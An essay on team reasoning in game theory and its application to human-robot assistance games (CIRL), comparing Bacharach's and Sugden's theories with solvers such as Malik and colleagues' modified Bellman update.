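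The reversed code, in which making paperclips is a request for staples, is also an equilibrium. When the person makes two paperclips, θ is below 39/88 and averages about 0.22, so the robot's best reply is 90 staples. And if the robot treats paperclips as a request for staples, a person who wants staples should make paperclips. The pair earns 68.28, slightly less than with the direct code, because the two items the person makes are usually the kind she values less.

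If the two players use different codes, the results are much worse:

| | Robot reads the direct code | Robot reads the reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Person uses the direct code | 69.27 | 24.80 |
| Person uses the reversed code | 23.87 | 68.28 |

The game thus contains a Hi-Lo problem, as the drinks game did. Matching codes is worth about 45, and matching on the better code adds only about 1. Unless the robot is about 60 per cent sure which code the person is using, its best answer to two staples or two paperclips is to hedge with 50 of each.

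There are also intermediate codes, such as one in which the robot reads two staples as a request for 50 of each and one of each as a request for staples. There are six ways to match the person's three actions with the robot's three, and each produces an equilibrium. The direct code is the best of the six and the fully reversed code is the worst.

### What could select the better code

One answer is that the outcome depends on the starting point. Players who take turns replying reach the direct code if they begin with the expert's policy, but stay with the reversed code if they begin with a person who uses it. The replies themselves do not favour the better equilibrium, but the expert's policy is a natural place to begin because it is what the person would do if the robot weren't there. That policy also leans toward the direct code, because the expert values her own two items. If only the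 robot's items counted, she would have no reason to make one thing over another, and the two codes would be equally good.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac examine when this starting point is good enough. Their robot first imagines a person who ignores the robot, then a robot that assumes she is an expert, and then a person who anticipates that robot. The real robot replies to this last person. They prove that this single round of replies reaches an optimal equilibrium in a class of games they call action-separable.

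In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the next block for shape A has to go on the side, while for shape B it can go on the side or on top. If the robot assumes the person is an expert, it treats a side block as only weak evidence for A, since half the people building B would also put one there. Its belief in A rises from b to 2b/(1 + b), which is still below one half if b began below one third. The person then can't get shape A built, whatever she does. But if she anticipates how the robot will interpret her move, she has a reason to put the block on top when she wants B, because that rules out A. A robot that expects her to do this can read a side block as a request for A.

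Each imagined player in this chain replies to the one before, and none asks which pair of policies is best. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do treat the two players as a single "hive mind" when they calculate the value of later moves, but they assume that by then the robot knows the goal and there is no code left to choose.

The two-button game from the previous section shows that the expert can also be a poor starting point. An expert presses x whatever her goal, because x has the higher immediate reward, so the robot learns nothing about her goal and takes the safe option. If the robot would also take the safe option after y, the pair stays at 8.5, though it could get 10.6. Occasional mistakes don't help, because she is equally likely to press y by accident whichever goal she has. The game must therefore lie outside Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's class.

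Salience is another possible answer. Two players might both choose the direct code because it stands out, since making paperclips is an obvious way to ask for paperclips. This is a plausible prediction about people, and a designer could build the same assumption into a robot. But it doesn't explain why a rational player should choose the code that stands out unless she already expects the other player to do so. Gold and Sugden make a related point about Hi-Lo. They note that most plausible theories of imperfect rationality predict that players will choose High more often than Low, but they find it unsatisfactory to need imperfections to explain behaviour in such a simple game. Starting from an expert has the same drawback, because the expert overlooks the robot.

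Team reasoning needs no starting policy. Apart from ties at the exact thresholds, the direct code is the only pair of policies with the highest expected reward, so each player can infer that she should do her part in it. In the button game, the same inference leads the players to the 10.6 code, but replying to an expert doesn't. Team reasoning does require common knowledge that both players identify with the pair they form.

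### Can a different payoff replace the "we"?

Caring more about the other player doesn't help someone who still reasons as "I" reach the same result in Hi-Lo. Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, proves that disliking inequality and repaying kindness with kindness don't help either. People who dislike inequality have nothing to object to, because every outcome gives both players the same payoff. People who repay kindness with kindness have no reason to leave (Low, Low), because each is already doing the best she can for the other, given the other's choice.

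Duijf then constructs a motive that does work. He calls it participatory, because it represents someone who cares about the group actions she takes part in. Player i's payoff from a profile a is

uᵢ(a) = γ · mᵢ(a) + δ · max V(aᵢ)

Here mᵢ(a) is her ordinary payoff, and V(aᵢ) is the set of scores the team could get if she plays aᵢ and the others do anything. The second term is therefore the best team score that her action allows. The weights γ and δ measure how much she cares about each term.

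In a Hi-Lo game that pays 2 for High and 1 for Low, the second term is 2δ if she chooses High and δ if she chooses Low, regardless of what the other player does. If the other player chooses Low, her transformed payoff is 2δ from High and γ + δ from Low. So (Low, Low) is no longer an equilibrium when δ is greater than γ. Duijf proves a general version for γ = 0: if one profile is uniquely best for the team, it is the only equilibrium of the transformed game. He concludes that team reasoning can be viewed as a kind of payoff transformation, contrary to the consensus among its theorists.

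Colman (2022), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. His main objection is that transforming the payoffs still leaves each player reasoning as an individual. An argument about what "I" should do to achieve my objective can't be equivalent to an argument about what "we" should do to achieve ours, even if both recommend High. He also argues that if the payoffs already represent everything the players want, there is nothing left to transform. Duijf's players would then be solving a different game.

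Colman adds that a result like Duijf's is too easy to obtain. For any theory that predicts a particular profile, we can give every player a payoff of 1 if they all follow the prediction and 0 otherwise. Each player then has a reason to do what the theory predicts, though nobody would say that the new payoffs are the theory. He describes (High, High) as the only equilibrium of the transformed Hi-Lo game, but (Low, Low) is also one, since a player who switches alone still gets 0. Giving each player 1 for doing her own part, whatever the others do, would make (High, High) the only equilibrium without affecting his point.

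The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Duijf says that anyone who wants to keep team reasoning separate has to look beyond behaviour, for instance to the players' beliefs or how they reason. He also leaves open whether the motives he describes avoid team reasoning, because working out what is good for the team might itself require it. Colman is right that two theories can recommend the same choice without using the same reasoning. Duijf's result means that choosing High, or the direct code, does not show that a player reasons as "we".

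### A robot with a participatory payoff

Colman finds Duijf's motive psychologically odd. This hardly matters for a robot, because its designer can give it any payoff that can be computed. Suppose the robot in the office-supplies game has γ = 0 and δ = 1. It scores each of its policies by the highest expected reward any human policy could achieve alongside that policy. Reading the direct code scores 69.27 and reading the reversed code scores 68.28, so the robot chooses the direct code.

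The robot scores each of its policies by pairing it with the best human policy for it, then picks the policy with the highest score. This is the coordinator's search for the best pair, done in two stages. Colman makes a similar point about the formula in general, since its second term is what team reasoners are supposed to maximise. Duijf's worry about where the team's objective comes from is less serious here, because J supplies it. The calculation is therefore the same whether the robot is described as an individual with an unusual payoff or as a member of a team working out its part.

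Colman's own transformation would reward the robot for following the best pair of policies, so the designer would have to know that pair in advance and the robot would only have to follow it. With Duijf's formula, the robot compares the pairs itself.

The objection about changing the game is more serious for a robot than the one about psychology. In a CIRL game the robot's payoff is by definition the human's reward, so a robot with a participatory payoff is no longer playing that game. Suppose the person doesn't do her part and uses the reversed code, and the robot knows it. A robot that maximises her reward will switch to the reversed code, and she gets 68.28. The participatory robot still prefers the direct code because it belongs to the best pair, and she gets 23.87.

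Giving the robot some concern for the actual reward doesn't remove the problem. In the simple Hi-Lo game, δ only has to exceed γ for a player to choose High against someone who is certain to choose Low. In the paperclip and staple game, the direct code is only slightly better and a mismatch loses a lot of reward, so δ must be about 45 times γ before a robot choosing between the two codes would stick to the direct one. A robot with a participatory motive that strong would also ignore clear evidence that the person is using the other code. This behavior doesn't follow from Gold and Sugden's schema, which gives a conclusion only if the players have common knowledge that both identify with the team.

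## When the other player may not do its part: Bacharach's and Sugden's conditions

Common knowledge that both players identify with the pair is a demanding condition for a person and a robot. A designer can decide how the robot will reason, but not whether the person will think about the robot at all when she presses a button. Bacharach and Sugden both asked what a team reasoner should do when she can't be sure the others will do their part. Bacharach's team reasoner estimates how likely the others are to reason as she does, then does her part in the plan that is best for the team given the chance that some of them don't. Sugden's team reasoner joins a plan only when she has good grounds to believe the others will too. Both men wrote about people, so applying their conditions to an assistance game is an inference from their work.

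### Seeing the problem as "ours"

For Bacharach, whether someone identifies with a group depends on her frame, the set of concepts she uses to think about her situation. As Gold and Sugden present his theory, she can team reason only if her frame includes the concept "we". Bacharach compared this to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Someone in a Prisoner's Dilemma may notice that both players gain if both cooperate and see a problem for "us", or notice that the other player could double-cross her and see a problem for "me".

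Bacharach thought that players are more likely to think as "we" when a game has strong interdependence, which means roughly that some equilibrium is worse for every player than another outcome they could reach. He thought they are less likely to do so when one player could gain by double-crossing the other. Assistance games should encourage thinking as "we" on both counts. The two-button game has equilibria worth 8.5 and 10.4 as well as the best one, worth 10.6, and neither player can gain by double-crossing a partner who receives the same reward. But Bacharach had human partners in mind, and a person may never think of herself and a machine as "us".

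Some evidence suggests that people are less willing to do their part with an AI than with another person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with either another person or an AI agent, and cooperated less with the AI. According to a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, a research funder, participants expected the AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they returned its cooperation less often and exploited it more. People have nothing to gain by exploiting the robot in an assistance game, so a designer can't use these results to predict how often they would do their part in one.

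Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, separates the steps a person has to go through: noticing that the group could act together, then seeing the group's goal as a reason for her own choice, and then acting on that reason. For Bacharach, psychological processes carry her from each step to the next. He wrote ω for the probability that a group member team reasons. In a footnote he split ω into v, the probability that she identifies with the group, and p, the probability that identifying leads her to team reason, so that ω = pv. He usually took p to be 1.

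### Teams with missing members

Let S be the whole group and T the members who identify with it. Gold and Sugden describe two kinds of reasoning for cases where T may be smaller than S.

In restricted team reasoning, the members of T know which members of S are not in T. Each does her part in whatever is best for all of S, given what those outside T will do. The idea goes back to Regan's cooperative utilitarianism, according to which people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating and take everyone else's behaviour as given.

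In circumspect team reasoning, nobody knows which members of S are missing from T. Each member of S belongs to T with probability ω, independently of the others. A protocol is a plan that names an action for everyone in S, but only those in T carry it out. The members of T follow the protocol with the highest expected value for the group, allowing for the chance that some members of S will do something else.

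This takes an unusual kind of common knowledge, because a member doesn't know who the other members are. Gold and Sugden compare it to an underground organisation whose recruits all swear the same oath. A recruit may know only a few of her comrades, but she knows what any other recruit has sworn. Bacharach supposed that when a person comes to see a problem as "ours", she also gets a sense of ω, that is, of how likely others are to see it that way. A robot would have to estimate ω from data, or its designer would have to supply it.

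The Prisoner's Dilemma from Gold and Sugden shows how ω affects the plan. Mutual cooperation is worth 8 on average, mutual defection 6 and a lone defection 5. Anyone who doesn't think of the game as "ours" defects. If the protocol is for both to cooperate, its expected value is

8ω² + 10ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)²

This is more than the 6 from mutual defection only if ω is above one half. Below that, a circumspect team reasoner also defects, because defecting is better for the team.

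In an assistance game, when ω is 1 for both players, the best protocol is the optimal joint policy. At the other extreme, the robot knows that the person isn't reasoning as part of a team, so T contains only the robot, and restricted team reasoning leads it to the best reply to her behaviour. This reply is the solution to the POMDP in which the human is part of the environment. A robot that reasoned as an individual would reach the same policy, because its own payoff is also J. If the robot knew that the person was using the reversed code, restricted team reasoning would therefore lead it to read that code, whereas the robot with the participatory payoff kept reading the direct one.

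### Rules from signals to actions

Bacharach built these ideas into a more general model, the unreliable team interaction. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, a set of lectures, give a version with these parts:

- a set of players, and a list of the teams they might act for, where a single player can count as a team of one;
- a payoff function vₖ for each team k;
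- a set of signals;
- a type for each player, which is the team she acts for on this occasion;
- a probability distribution Ω over signals and types, which everyone knows.

A protocol for a team gives each member an action for every signal. If α is a list of protocols, one for each team, its expected value for team k is

EVₖ(α) = Σ Ω(s, t) · vₖ(α₁(s), …, αₙ(s))

The sum runs over every signal s and every assignment t of players to teams, and αᵢ(s) is what player i does after signal s under the protocol of the team she is acting for. The protocols are in equilibrium if no team could do better by changing its protocol while the others keep theirs. Pacuit and Roy point out that this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game whose players are the teams.

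The coordinator's decision rule has the same form, with the values of θ in place of the signals, and in both cases the choice depends on the expected value of the whole plan. The models differ in that Pacuit and Roy's players all respond to the same signal, which doesn't affect the payoffs, whereas in a CIRL game only the human sees θ and the reward depends on it. To fit a CIRL game, Pacuit and Roy's model would have to give each player her own signal and make the payoffs depend on the human's. With those changes, if both players are certain to act for the pair, the expected value of a protocol is J. In this sense the CIRL reduction is the case ω = 1.

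If the human might not follow the protocol, the calculation also needs a policy d for what she does instead. When the robot is certain to do its part, the expected value becomes

J_ω(πᴴ, πᴿ) = ω · J(πᴴ, πᴿ) + (1 − ω) · J(d, πᴿ)

The coordinator's method still works if d depends only on the current state and θ. The coordinator must also track whether the human is following the protocol, which doubles the number of hidden states. The belief update no longer eliminates a goal when the human takes an action that the rule wouldn't produce for that goal.

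In the Prisoner's Dilemma, individual reasoning determines d, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. It doesn't determine d in an assistance game, where what a person does when she isn't reasoning as "we" depends on what she expects from the robot. A designer who wants to use ω therefore has to make a separate assumption about what she does in that case.

Pacuit and Roy also compare a team reasoner with a "benefactor", a player who wants the team's payoff to be high but chooses her own action as an individual. Every equilibrium between teams is also an equilibrium among benefactors, but benefactors can get stuck in other equilibria too. As an example, Pacuit and Roy say that cooperation is an equilibrium among benefactors once ω reaches 1/6 but is best for the team only from 1/3. Those thresholds don't fit the payoffs they give. With those payoffs, each extra cooperator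 adds 1 to the team's payoff, so cooperation is best for the team whenever ω is above zero.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium for two benefactors as long as ω is at least 1/4, although the pair would do better if both defected when ω is below 1/2. Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium, however high ω is. The payoffs of a CIRL game make the robot a benefactor from the start. It is also a team reasoner if it compares protocols, but not if it compares only its own actions.

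### The button game with an unreliable human

Suppose that in the two-button game the human follows the protocol with probability ω, and otherwise always presses x, like an expert who ignores the robot. The robot can't tell which she is doing, but it always does its own part. Bacharach didn't study this game, but his method applies to it directly.

The coordinator's plan is "x for goal 1, y for goal 2", and the robot serves whichever goal the press indicates. If the human follows the plan, the pair gets 10.6. If she doesn't, the robot sees x every time and serves goal 1, which is right 60 per cent of the time, so the pair gets 1 + 6 = 7. The expected value is 7 + 3.6ω.

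In an alternative plan, the human presses y for goal 1 and x for goal 2, and the robot serves goal 1 after y but takes the safe option after x. If the human follows this plan, the pair gets 10 when she has goal 1 and 8.5 when she has goal 2, which averages 9.4. If she doesn't follow it, she presses x, the robot takes the safe option and the pair gets 8.5. If ω is the probability that she follows the plan, its expected value is 8.5 + 0.9ω.

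| Human's rule | Robot after x | Expected value | ω = 1 | ω = 0.8 | ω = 5/9 | ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x for goal 1, y for goal 2 | Serves goal 1 | 7 + 3.6ω | 10.60 | 9.88 | 9.00 | 8.08 |
| x for goal 1, y for goal 2 | Safe option | 8.5 + 0.6ω | 9.10 | 8.98 | 8.83 | 8.68 |
| y for goal 1, x for goal 2 | Serves goal 2 | 5 + 5.4ω | 10.40 | 9.32 | 8.00 | 6.62 |
| y for goal 1, x for goal 2 | Safe option | 8.5 + 0.9ω | 9.40 | 9.22 | 9.00 | 8.77 |
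| Always x | Safe option | 8.5 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

In the first four rows, the robot serves the goal that y stands for when it sees y. The first plan is the best of all 36 when ω is above 5/9, and the plan in the fourth row is best when ω is strictly between 0 and 5/9.

This is because only a human who is following the protocol ever presses y. The robot can therefore trust y however low ω is, and each time it sees y the pair gets 10 instead of the 8.5 it would get from x and the safe option. If the robot can't trust x, the pair should use y for the more common goal, which gains the extra 1.5 on 60 per cent of occasions instead of 40. If the human is reliable enough for the robot to trust x as well, the robot can tell the goal from either press, and she might as well use the rewarding button for the more common goal.

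Both players must change at 5/9. The human reverses her code, while the robot stops trusting x and begins to read y as goal 1. If the robot made this change alone, a human still following the old plan would get only 5.1 on average. A robot that only replied to the human's current code would never make this change. It would trust x until ω fell to one half, then take the safe option after x and go on reading y as goal 2. At ω = 0.3 this policy is worth 8.68, compared with 8.77 for the best protocol. The gap is small in this game, but the robot can't close it by improving only its own half of the plan.

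Assuming that ω is 1 can be a worse mistake. When ω is below 5/12, the coordinator's plan earns less than the pair would get if the human always pressed x and the robot always took the safe option. For example, the plan earns 8.08 if people follow it only 30 per cent of the time.

A human who is following the protocol knows that she is, so nothing is unreliable from her point of view. Even so, when ω is below 5/9 she should use the code that suits an unreliable human, because the robot can't distinguish her from one. To choose it, she needs to know ω and to know that the robot is using the same number. Bacharach's method relaxes the assumption that everyone identifies with the team, but it still requires the members who do to share a lot of knowledge.

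### Assurance before action

Sugden thought Bacharach's team reasoners were too willing to act alone. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014), he describes a game in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone cooperator loses 1 while the defector gains 2. If the team's payoff is the sum of the players' payoffs, cooperating adds 1 to it whatever the other player does. Bacharach's team reasoner will therefore cooperate even when she is almost certain that the other will defect. Sugden objects that this leaves no place for reciprocity, which he considers essential to cooperation for mutual benefit.

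His own proposal dates from *The logic of team reasoning* (2003). Gold and Sugden turn it into a schema, which they call mutually assured team reasoning:

1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S and accept U as its goal.
3. Each of us has reciprocal reason to believe that the others do so too.
4. Each of us also has reciprocal reason to believe that the others endorse this schema and act on it.
5. All of us have common reason to believe that U is highest under A and under no other profile.

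Conclusion: I should choose my component of A.

A person has reason to believe something if she can infer it from propositions she accepts, by rules of inference she accepts. The reason is reciprocal if it concerns only the other members. I then have reason to believe that you will act on the schema, reason to believe that you have reason to believe that I will, and so on. In the third and fourth premises, Gold and Sugden use reciprocal rather than common reason to believe, because common reason to believe would include a premise about what I will do, which I am using the schema to work out.

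The fourth premise refers to the schema it belongs to, which looks circular. Gold and Sugden answer with the example of a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies is committed, but doesn't have to do anything until enough others have ratified too. Similarly, endorsing the schema commits someone to a way of reasoning that doesn't affect her actions until she has assurance about the others.

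Assurance alone isn't enough either. As Gold explains, a person could be sure everyone else would do their parts and still have to decide whether she wanted to reason in this way. The participants who expected the AI to cooperate and then exploited it may have been in this position.

Public promises can provide assurance, and so can experience. Gold and Sugden's example is the practice of giving directions to strangers who ask. Someone who has often seen people do this has evidence that others take part, though she must still decide whether to take part herself. Sugden doesn't say how much assurance is enough, and he doesn't use a calculation like the one that produced 5/9 instead. Gold notes that Sugden's team reasoners don't maximise expected utility when they are uncertain about each other.

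### Whether a program is an assurance

Suppose the robot stores the table "after x, serve goal 1; after y, serve goal 2", and the manufacturer prints it on the robot's case. The human then has very strong grounds for believing that the robot will do its part, but she doesn't have the assurance that Sugden's schema requires. That assurance concerns how the robot reasons and what it has reason to believe about her, and the table contains nothing about her.

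She also no longer needs the schema, because she can find her best reply without asking what "we" should do. Once she knows what the robot will do after each press, she can work out that x is worth 11 and y is worth 0 when she has goal 1, and that y is worth 10 and x is worth 1 when she has goal 2. Her best reply is therefore to press x when she has goal 1 and y when she has goal 2.

Roth (2014) raises a general version of this difficulty. He argues that for team reasoning to differ fundamentally from individual instrumental reasoning, a team reasoner's belief that the others also team reason must be rational without being based on evidence. The printed table shows why someone might think so. If the human has enough evidence about what the robot will do, she can work out what to do by individual reasoning.

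Sugden could reply that evidence about how the robot reasons is different from evidence about what it will do. Suppose the human knows that the robot looks for the best pair of policies and does its part if it expects her to do hers. She still doesn't know what it will do after x, because that depends on what it expects from her, which depends on what it thinks she expects from it, so reasoning by best replies is circular. The schema lets her avoid this circularity by working out the best pair herself, and she can then predict the robot's behaviour even in a game they have never played. So her belief can rest on evidence and still depend partly on team reasoning. This reply is convincing for a robot that compares whole policies, but not for one that follows a table.

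The robot also needs assurance about the human. No programmer can install that, but the robot could get some from experience. Suppose a person either always follows the coordinator's code or always presses x, and the robot at first treats these as equally likely. A follower presses x 60 per cent of the time, so five presses of x in a row lower the probability that she is a follower to about 7 per cent, while a single press of y raises it to 100 per cent.

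### Whether a robot can endorse a way of reasoning

Sugden treats endorsing team reasoning as a decision. A robot that can reason in only one way doesn't seem to have made any decision. If its designer chose the program, perhaps the designer endorsed team reasoning instead.

The best reply is that Sugden requires little for endorsement. As Gold and Sugden describe his view, to endorse a logic is to accept the conclusions that can be derived in it, and no further standard of validity shows whether one ought to. A program can do this by deriving "I should choose my component of A" from the premises and then acting on it. Jurgis Karpus and Gold suggest that team reasoning might be a theory of what a system computes and why, which leaves open how it does so. At that level of description, a robot that runs the schema counts as team reasoning no less than a person who follows it without noticing.

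This answers the worry that machines can't reason, but not the worry about choice. The treaty analogy works only if a country is free not to ratify. A designer could give the robot both individual and team reasoning and let it switch between them according to the evidence, but she would have written the rule for switching too. People don't choose their dispositions from nothing either, so perhaps this shows only that Sugden's notion of endorsement is hard to make precise. The robot fits Bacharach's theory more easily, because in that theory nobody chooses whether to identify with a team. The robot has to represent the problem as one for the pair, and a designer can build it to do that.

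### Who benefits

Sugden's 2014 account adds a requirement that is harder for a robot to meet. The members of a team must aim at their common interests, so that each of them benefits. He measures each player's benefit against her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In a two-player game, a pair of strategies is a mutually beneficial practice if it gives both players more than their maximin payoffs.

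The button game easily meets this requirement if we treat the reward as a measure of both players' interests. The human can guarantee 5 by always pressing x, since even a robot that always served goal 2 would be right 40 per cent of the time. The robot can guarantee 7.5 by always taking the safe option. The best code gives each of them 10.6. But the reverse code, at 10.4, and the pair with no communication, at 8.5, are also mutually beneficial practices.

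Sugden accepts this consequence. He counts (Low, Low) in Hi-Lo as a mutually beneficial practice, and he wants team reasoning to include following conventions that are less than ideal. Road users, for example, follow many informal rules about who gives way to whom. They couldn't have derived these rules by working out the best way to manage traffic, and the rules may not be the best ones. On this account a team doesn't have to find the optimal joint policy, so a person and a robot might team reason without anyone solving the coordinator's problem.

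The difficulty is in treating the reward as a measure of the robot's interests. Sugden defines a player's payoffs as the value of the outcomes for her own interests, as she judges them. In a CIRL game, the robot's payoff is a copy of the human's. It represents what the designer wants the robot to pursue, so J would not include the robot's own interests even if it had any.

One of Sugden's examples suggests he might deny that a human and a robot with no interests benefit mutually. Three drivers are stuck in a snowdrift, and two of them dig while the third waits. All three end up better off than if nobody had dug, but Sugden denies that the benefit is mutual, because the diggers gain nothing from the third driver's part in the arrangement. The robot likewise gains nothing from the human's part.

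One reply is that Sugden mainly wanted to protect people from being made worse off by team reasoning, and a robot with no interests can't be worse off. This would be enough if the condition were only that nobody loses, but his definition requires that everybody gains. A second reply is that mutually assured team reasoning, as Gold and Sugden formulate it, doesn't mention mutual benefit, so a robot could satisfy that schema and still fall short of the later account.

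The second reply is that the robot acts on behalf of somebody who does have interests. Sugden argues that a baker and a customer can each intend their exchange to benefit both of them, even though self-interest alone would lead them to make it. A manufacturer and a customer could have the same intention, with the robot carrying out the manufacturer's side of the bargain. People do seem to care whether a machine is acting for another person. Tuloisela (2024), a thesis that reviews experiments on cooperation with AI, concludes that people's concern for others tends to persist when they know that another person will receive the AI's payoffs.

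But this reply changes the team's members to the customer and the manufacturer, so the team's objective has to include the manufacturer's profit, which is not part of J. If the robot acts only for its user, the user is the only team member with any interests, so there can be no mutual benefit.

### One robot, two verdicts

Suppose a robot knows that ω is 0.7, compares all the protocols in the button game and does its part in the best one, which is worth 9.52. For Bacharach, this is circumspect team reasoning as long as the robot represents the pair as a single agent, and the robot needs no further reason to follow the protocol. For Sugden, the robot has no assurance if three people in ten will ignore the protocol, so it isn't yet entitled to conclude that it should do its part.

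A robot that followed Sugden's schema would have to fall back on individual reasoning in the meantime. If it took the safe option after every press, the human would have no reason to press y and would see no sign that the robot was ready to read her code. Each might go on waiting for the other. A public commitment could end the wait. For example, the manufacturer might state how the robot reasons and which code it will use, and the robot would then know from the first press of y that the human had accepted. Bacharach's robot doesn't need this commitment or acceptance, because it reads the code from the first morning and accepts the risk of being wrong. When it is wrong, both players lose equally, though the human may be the only one who minds, so nobody exploits the robot.

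The theories also differ on a robot that fits in with its user's habits. Suppose the user has always pressed y for goal 1 and x for goal 2, and the robot has learned to read her presses that way, which earns 10.4. On Sugden's 2014 account, the two could be team reasoning, provided that each has assurance about the other and the robot passes the test of mutual benefit. They are following a practice that works, and it need not be the best one. On Bacharach's theory, if both identified with the pair and knew it, they would use the code worth 10.6. Since the user keeps to her habit regardless, the robot has to treat her as a non-member and do the best it can given what she does. The robot behaves the same way on either theory, but on Bacharach's it is the only member of the team.

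## Solvers that let the human respond to the robot

The coordinator chooses the user's policy for her, whereas a robot that adapts to her habits takes her policy as given. In three other solvers for assistance games, the planner also doesn't choose her policy. One uses her best reply to the robot, another uses the noisy choices of someone trying to inform the robot, and the third uses a model of how people actually behave.

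### Planning with the human's best reply

In the cooking game with ten recipes, the coordinator has more than four million options at each step, because it considers every rule the human could follow. In 2018, Malik and colleagues showed that a solver can skip nearly all of them. Their method modifies the Bellman update, the equation planning algorithms use to calculate a decision's value from the values of the situations it leads to.

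The solver searches over conditional plans for the robot. A conditional plan σ consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a follow-up plan σ(aᴴ) for each action the human might take. An example is "prepare meat now, then prepare bread if she prepares bread". The solver works backwards from the last step, so when it reaches σ it already knows what every follow-up plan is worth in each state and for each goal. The human knows her goal, so these values also determine her best action, and the solver fills that action in for her:

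V(σ; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(σ(aᴴ); s′, θ)

It then averages this value over the robot's belief about θ and picks the plan with the highest average. At each step, it only has to choose the robot's action. In the cooking game, the robot has four possible actions, however many recipes there are.

In the two-button game, the robot has nine plans. One serves goal 1 after x and goal 2 after y. The solver pairs it with the human's best reply, x for goal 1 and y for goal 2, which makes the plan worth 10.6. The reverse plan, which serves goal 2 after x and goal 1 after y, is worth 10.4. The next best plan, which serves goal 1 after x and takes the safe option after y, is worth 9.6. The solver therefore reaches the coordinator's answer without listing any rules for the human.

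The coordinator can't treat the goals one at a time, because its belief after an action depends on the human's whole rule. A conditional plan instead specifies the robot's response to each of her actions. Under a fixed plan, what she would do if she wanted soup doesn't affect what she gets when she wants a sandwich, so choosing the best action for each goal separately also gives the best rule. Malik and colleagues prove that the update never discards the optimal pair, because it always keeps the human's best action.

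With two ingredients and three recipes, standard value iteration took 395 seconds to find the optimal policy, and the modified version took 0.11 seconds. The standard version ran out of memory with four recipes, while the modified one solved a game with six in about 0.3 seconds. Malik and colleagues also built the update into approximate planners, which handled a game with about 10¹⁰ states.

### What is left of the coordinator's choice

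This solver finds the pair with the highest J by searching only the robot's plans. It scores each plan by the J the pair would get if the human responded to it as well as she could. The robot with Duijf's participatory payoff scored its policies in the same way.

Psychologists who study coordination call this kind of reasoning strong Stackelberg reasoning. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, describe players who choose the strategy that would give them the highest payoff if the other player could always anticipate it and give a best reply. In Hi-Lo, such a player compares the 2 she would get if the other anticipated High with the 1 she would get if the other anticipated Low, and chooses High without asking what "we" should do. Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining Strategic Coordination*, accordingly treat strong Stackelberg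 reasoning and team reasoning as rival explanations. In common-interest games the two lead to the same outcome because, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note, the best equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium.

The assumption is odd as an account of human reasoning, because two people who choose at the same moment can't really anticipate each other. It would hold for a robot with its plan printed on the case. The user would then have no reason to insist on a different code on days when that code would suit her better.

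The update also lets the solver replace the perfect human with an imperfect one. The solver then averages over her actions instead of taking the maximum, using any rule that turns the actions' values into probabilities. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. The values still depend on how the robot will react, so she still responds to it.

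With that change, the human's policy is no longer one that anyone would choose, since a coordinator would never instruct her to pick the second-best action one time in ten. Bacharach's circumspect team reasoner also allows for people who fail to follow the protocol, but the protocol still assigns them a part. In the Boltzmann model, her errors are a fact about the world, which a planner can exploit in strange ways. If β is 0.5 and her two options are worth 10 and 5, she earns about 9.6 on average. If the robot makes the second option worthless, her average rises to about 9.9, because she chooses it less often. The optimality proof applies only when the human is rational.

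Malik and colleagues compared the jointly optimal solution with standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the human cooks as if the robot already knew the recipe. In the joint solution, after the robot prepares meat, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup. The joint solution always produced the right recipe, while the standard one failed up to half the time.

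Another simulation varied the human's behaviour and the robot's model of it independently. When she acted as the joint solution prescribes, the pair succeeded 94 per cent of the time, averaged over four robots. When she ignored the robot's need to learn, they succeeded 70 per cent of the time, or 41 per cent if she also made Boltzmann errors. Changing the robot's model made much less difference, with the four robots' averages ranging from 66 to 77 per cent. Most of the benefit of the optimal pair therefore depended on the human's policy, which the robot doesn't control.

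A pilot study with 12 people gave some reason to think that people would teach a robot that expects it. Malik and colleagues told the participants which of two virtual robots was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that didn't. Ten preferred the student. The student clearly did better only when there were five recipes to distinguish, and its advantage across all the tasks was marginal (p = 0.08). Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots, so these descriptions may not have affected their choices much. Most participants were also young men with technical backgrounds.

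### A person who informs and a robot that expects it

A year before the modified update, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) objected in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that the original reduction needs rational players who can coordinate perfectly in advance. They looked for a solution without these assumptions, drawing on research on teaching. A teacher chooses examples that will lead the learner to the right conclusion, and the learner interprets them on the assumption that she chose them for that purpose. Fisac and colleagues call the teacher's behaviour pedagogic and the learner's pragmatic. The human in their model has no separate wish to teach, and informs the robot only as far as this helps the two of them complete the task.

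The robot moves first in each step and the human sees its move. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be what the pair can expect from a pair of actions when the robot's belief is b and the goal is θ. The solution has to satisfy four conditions together:

1. The human chooses aᴴ with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so she favours actions that lead to good results, including good results that come from informing the robot.
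2. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using those same probabilities as the likelihood of each action.
3. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected Q, given its belief and the human's probabilities.
4. Q equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of continuing from the new state with the robot's new belief.

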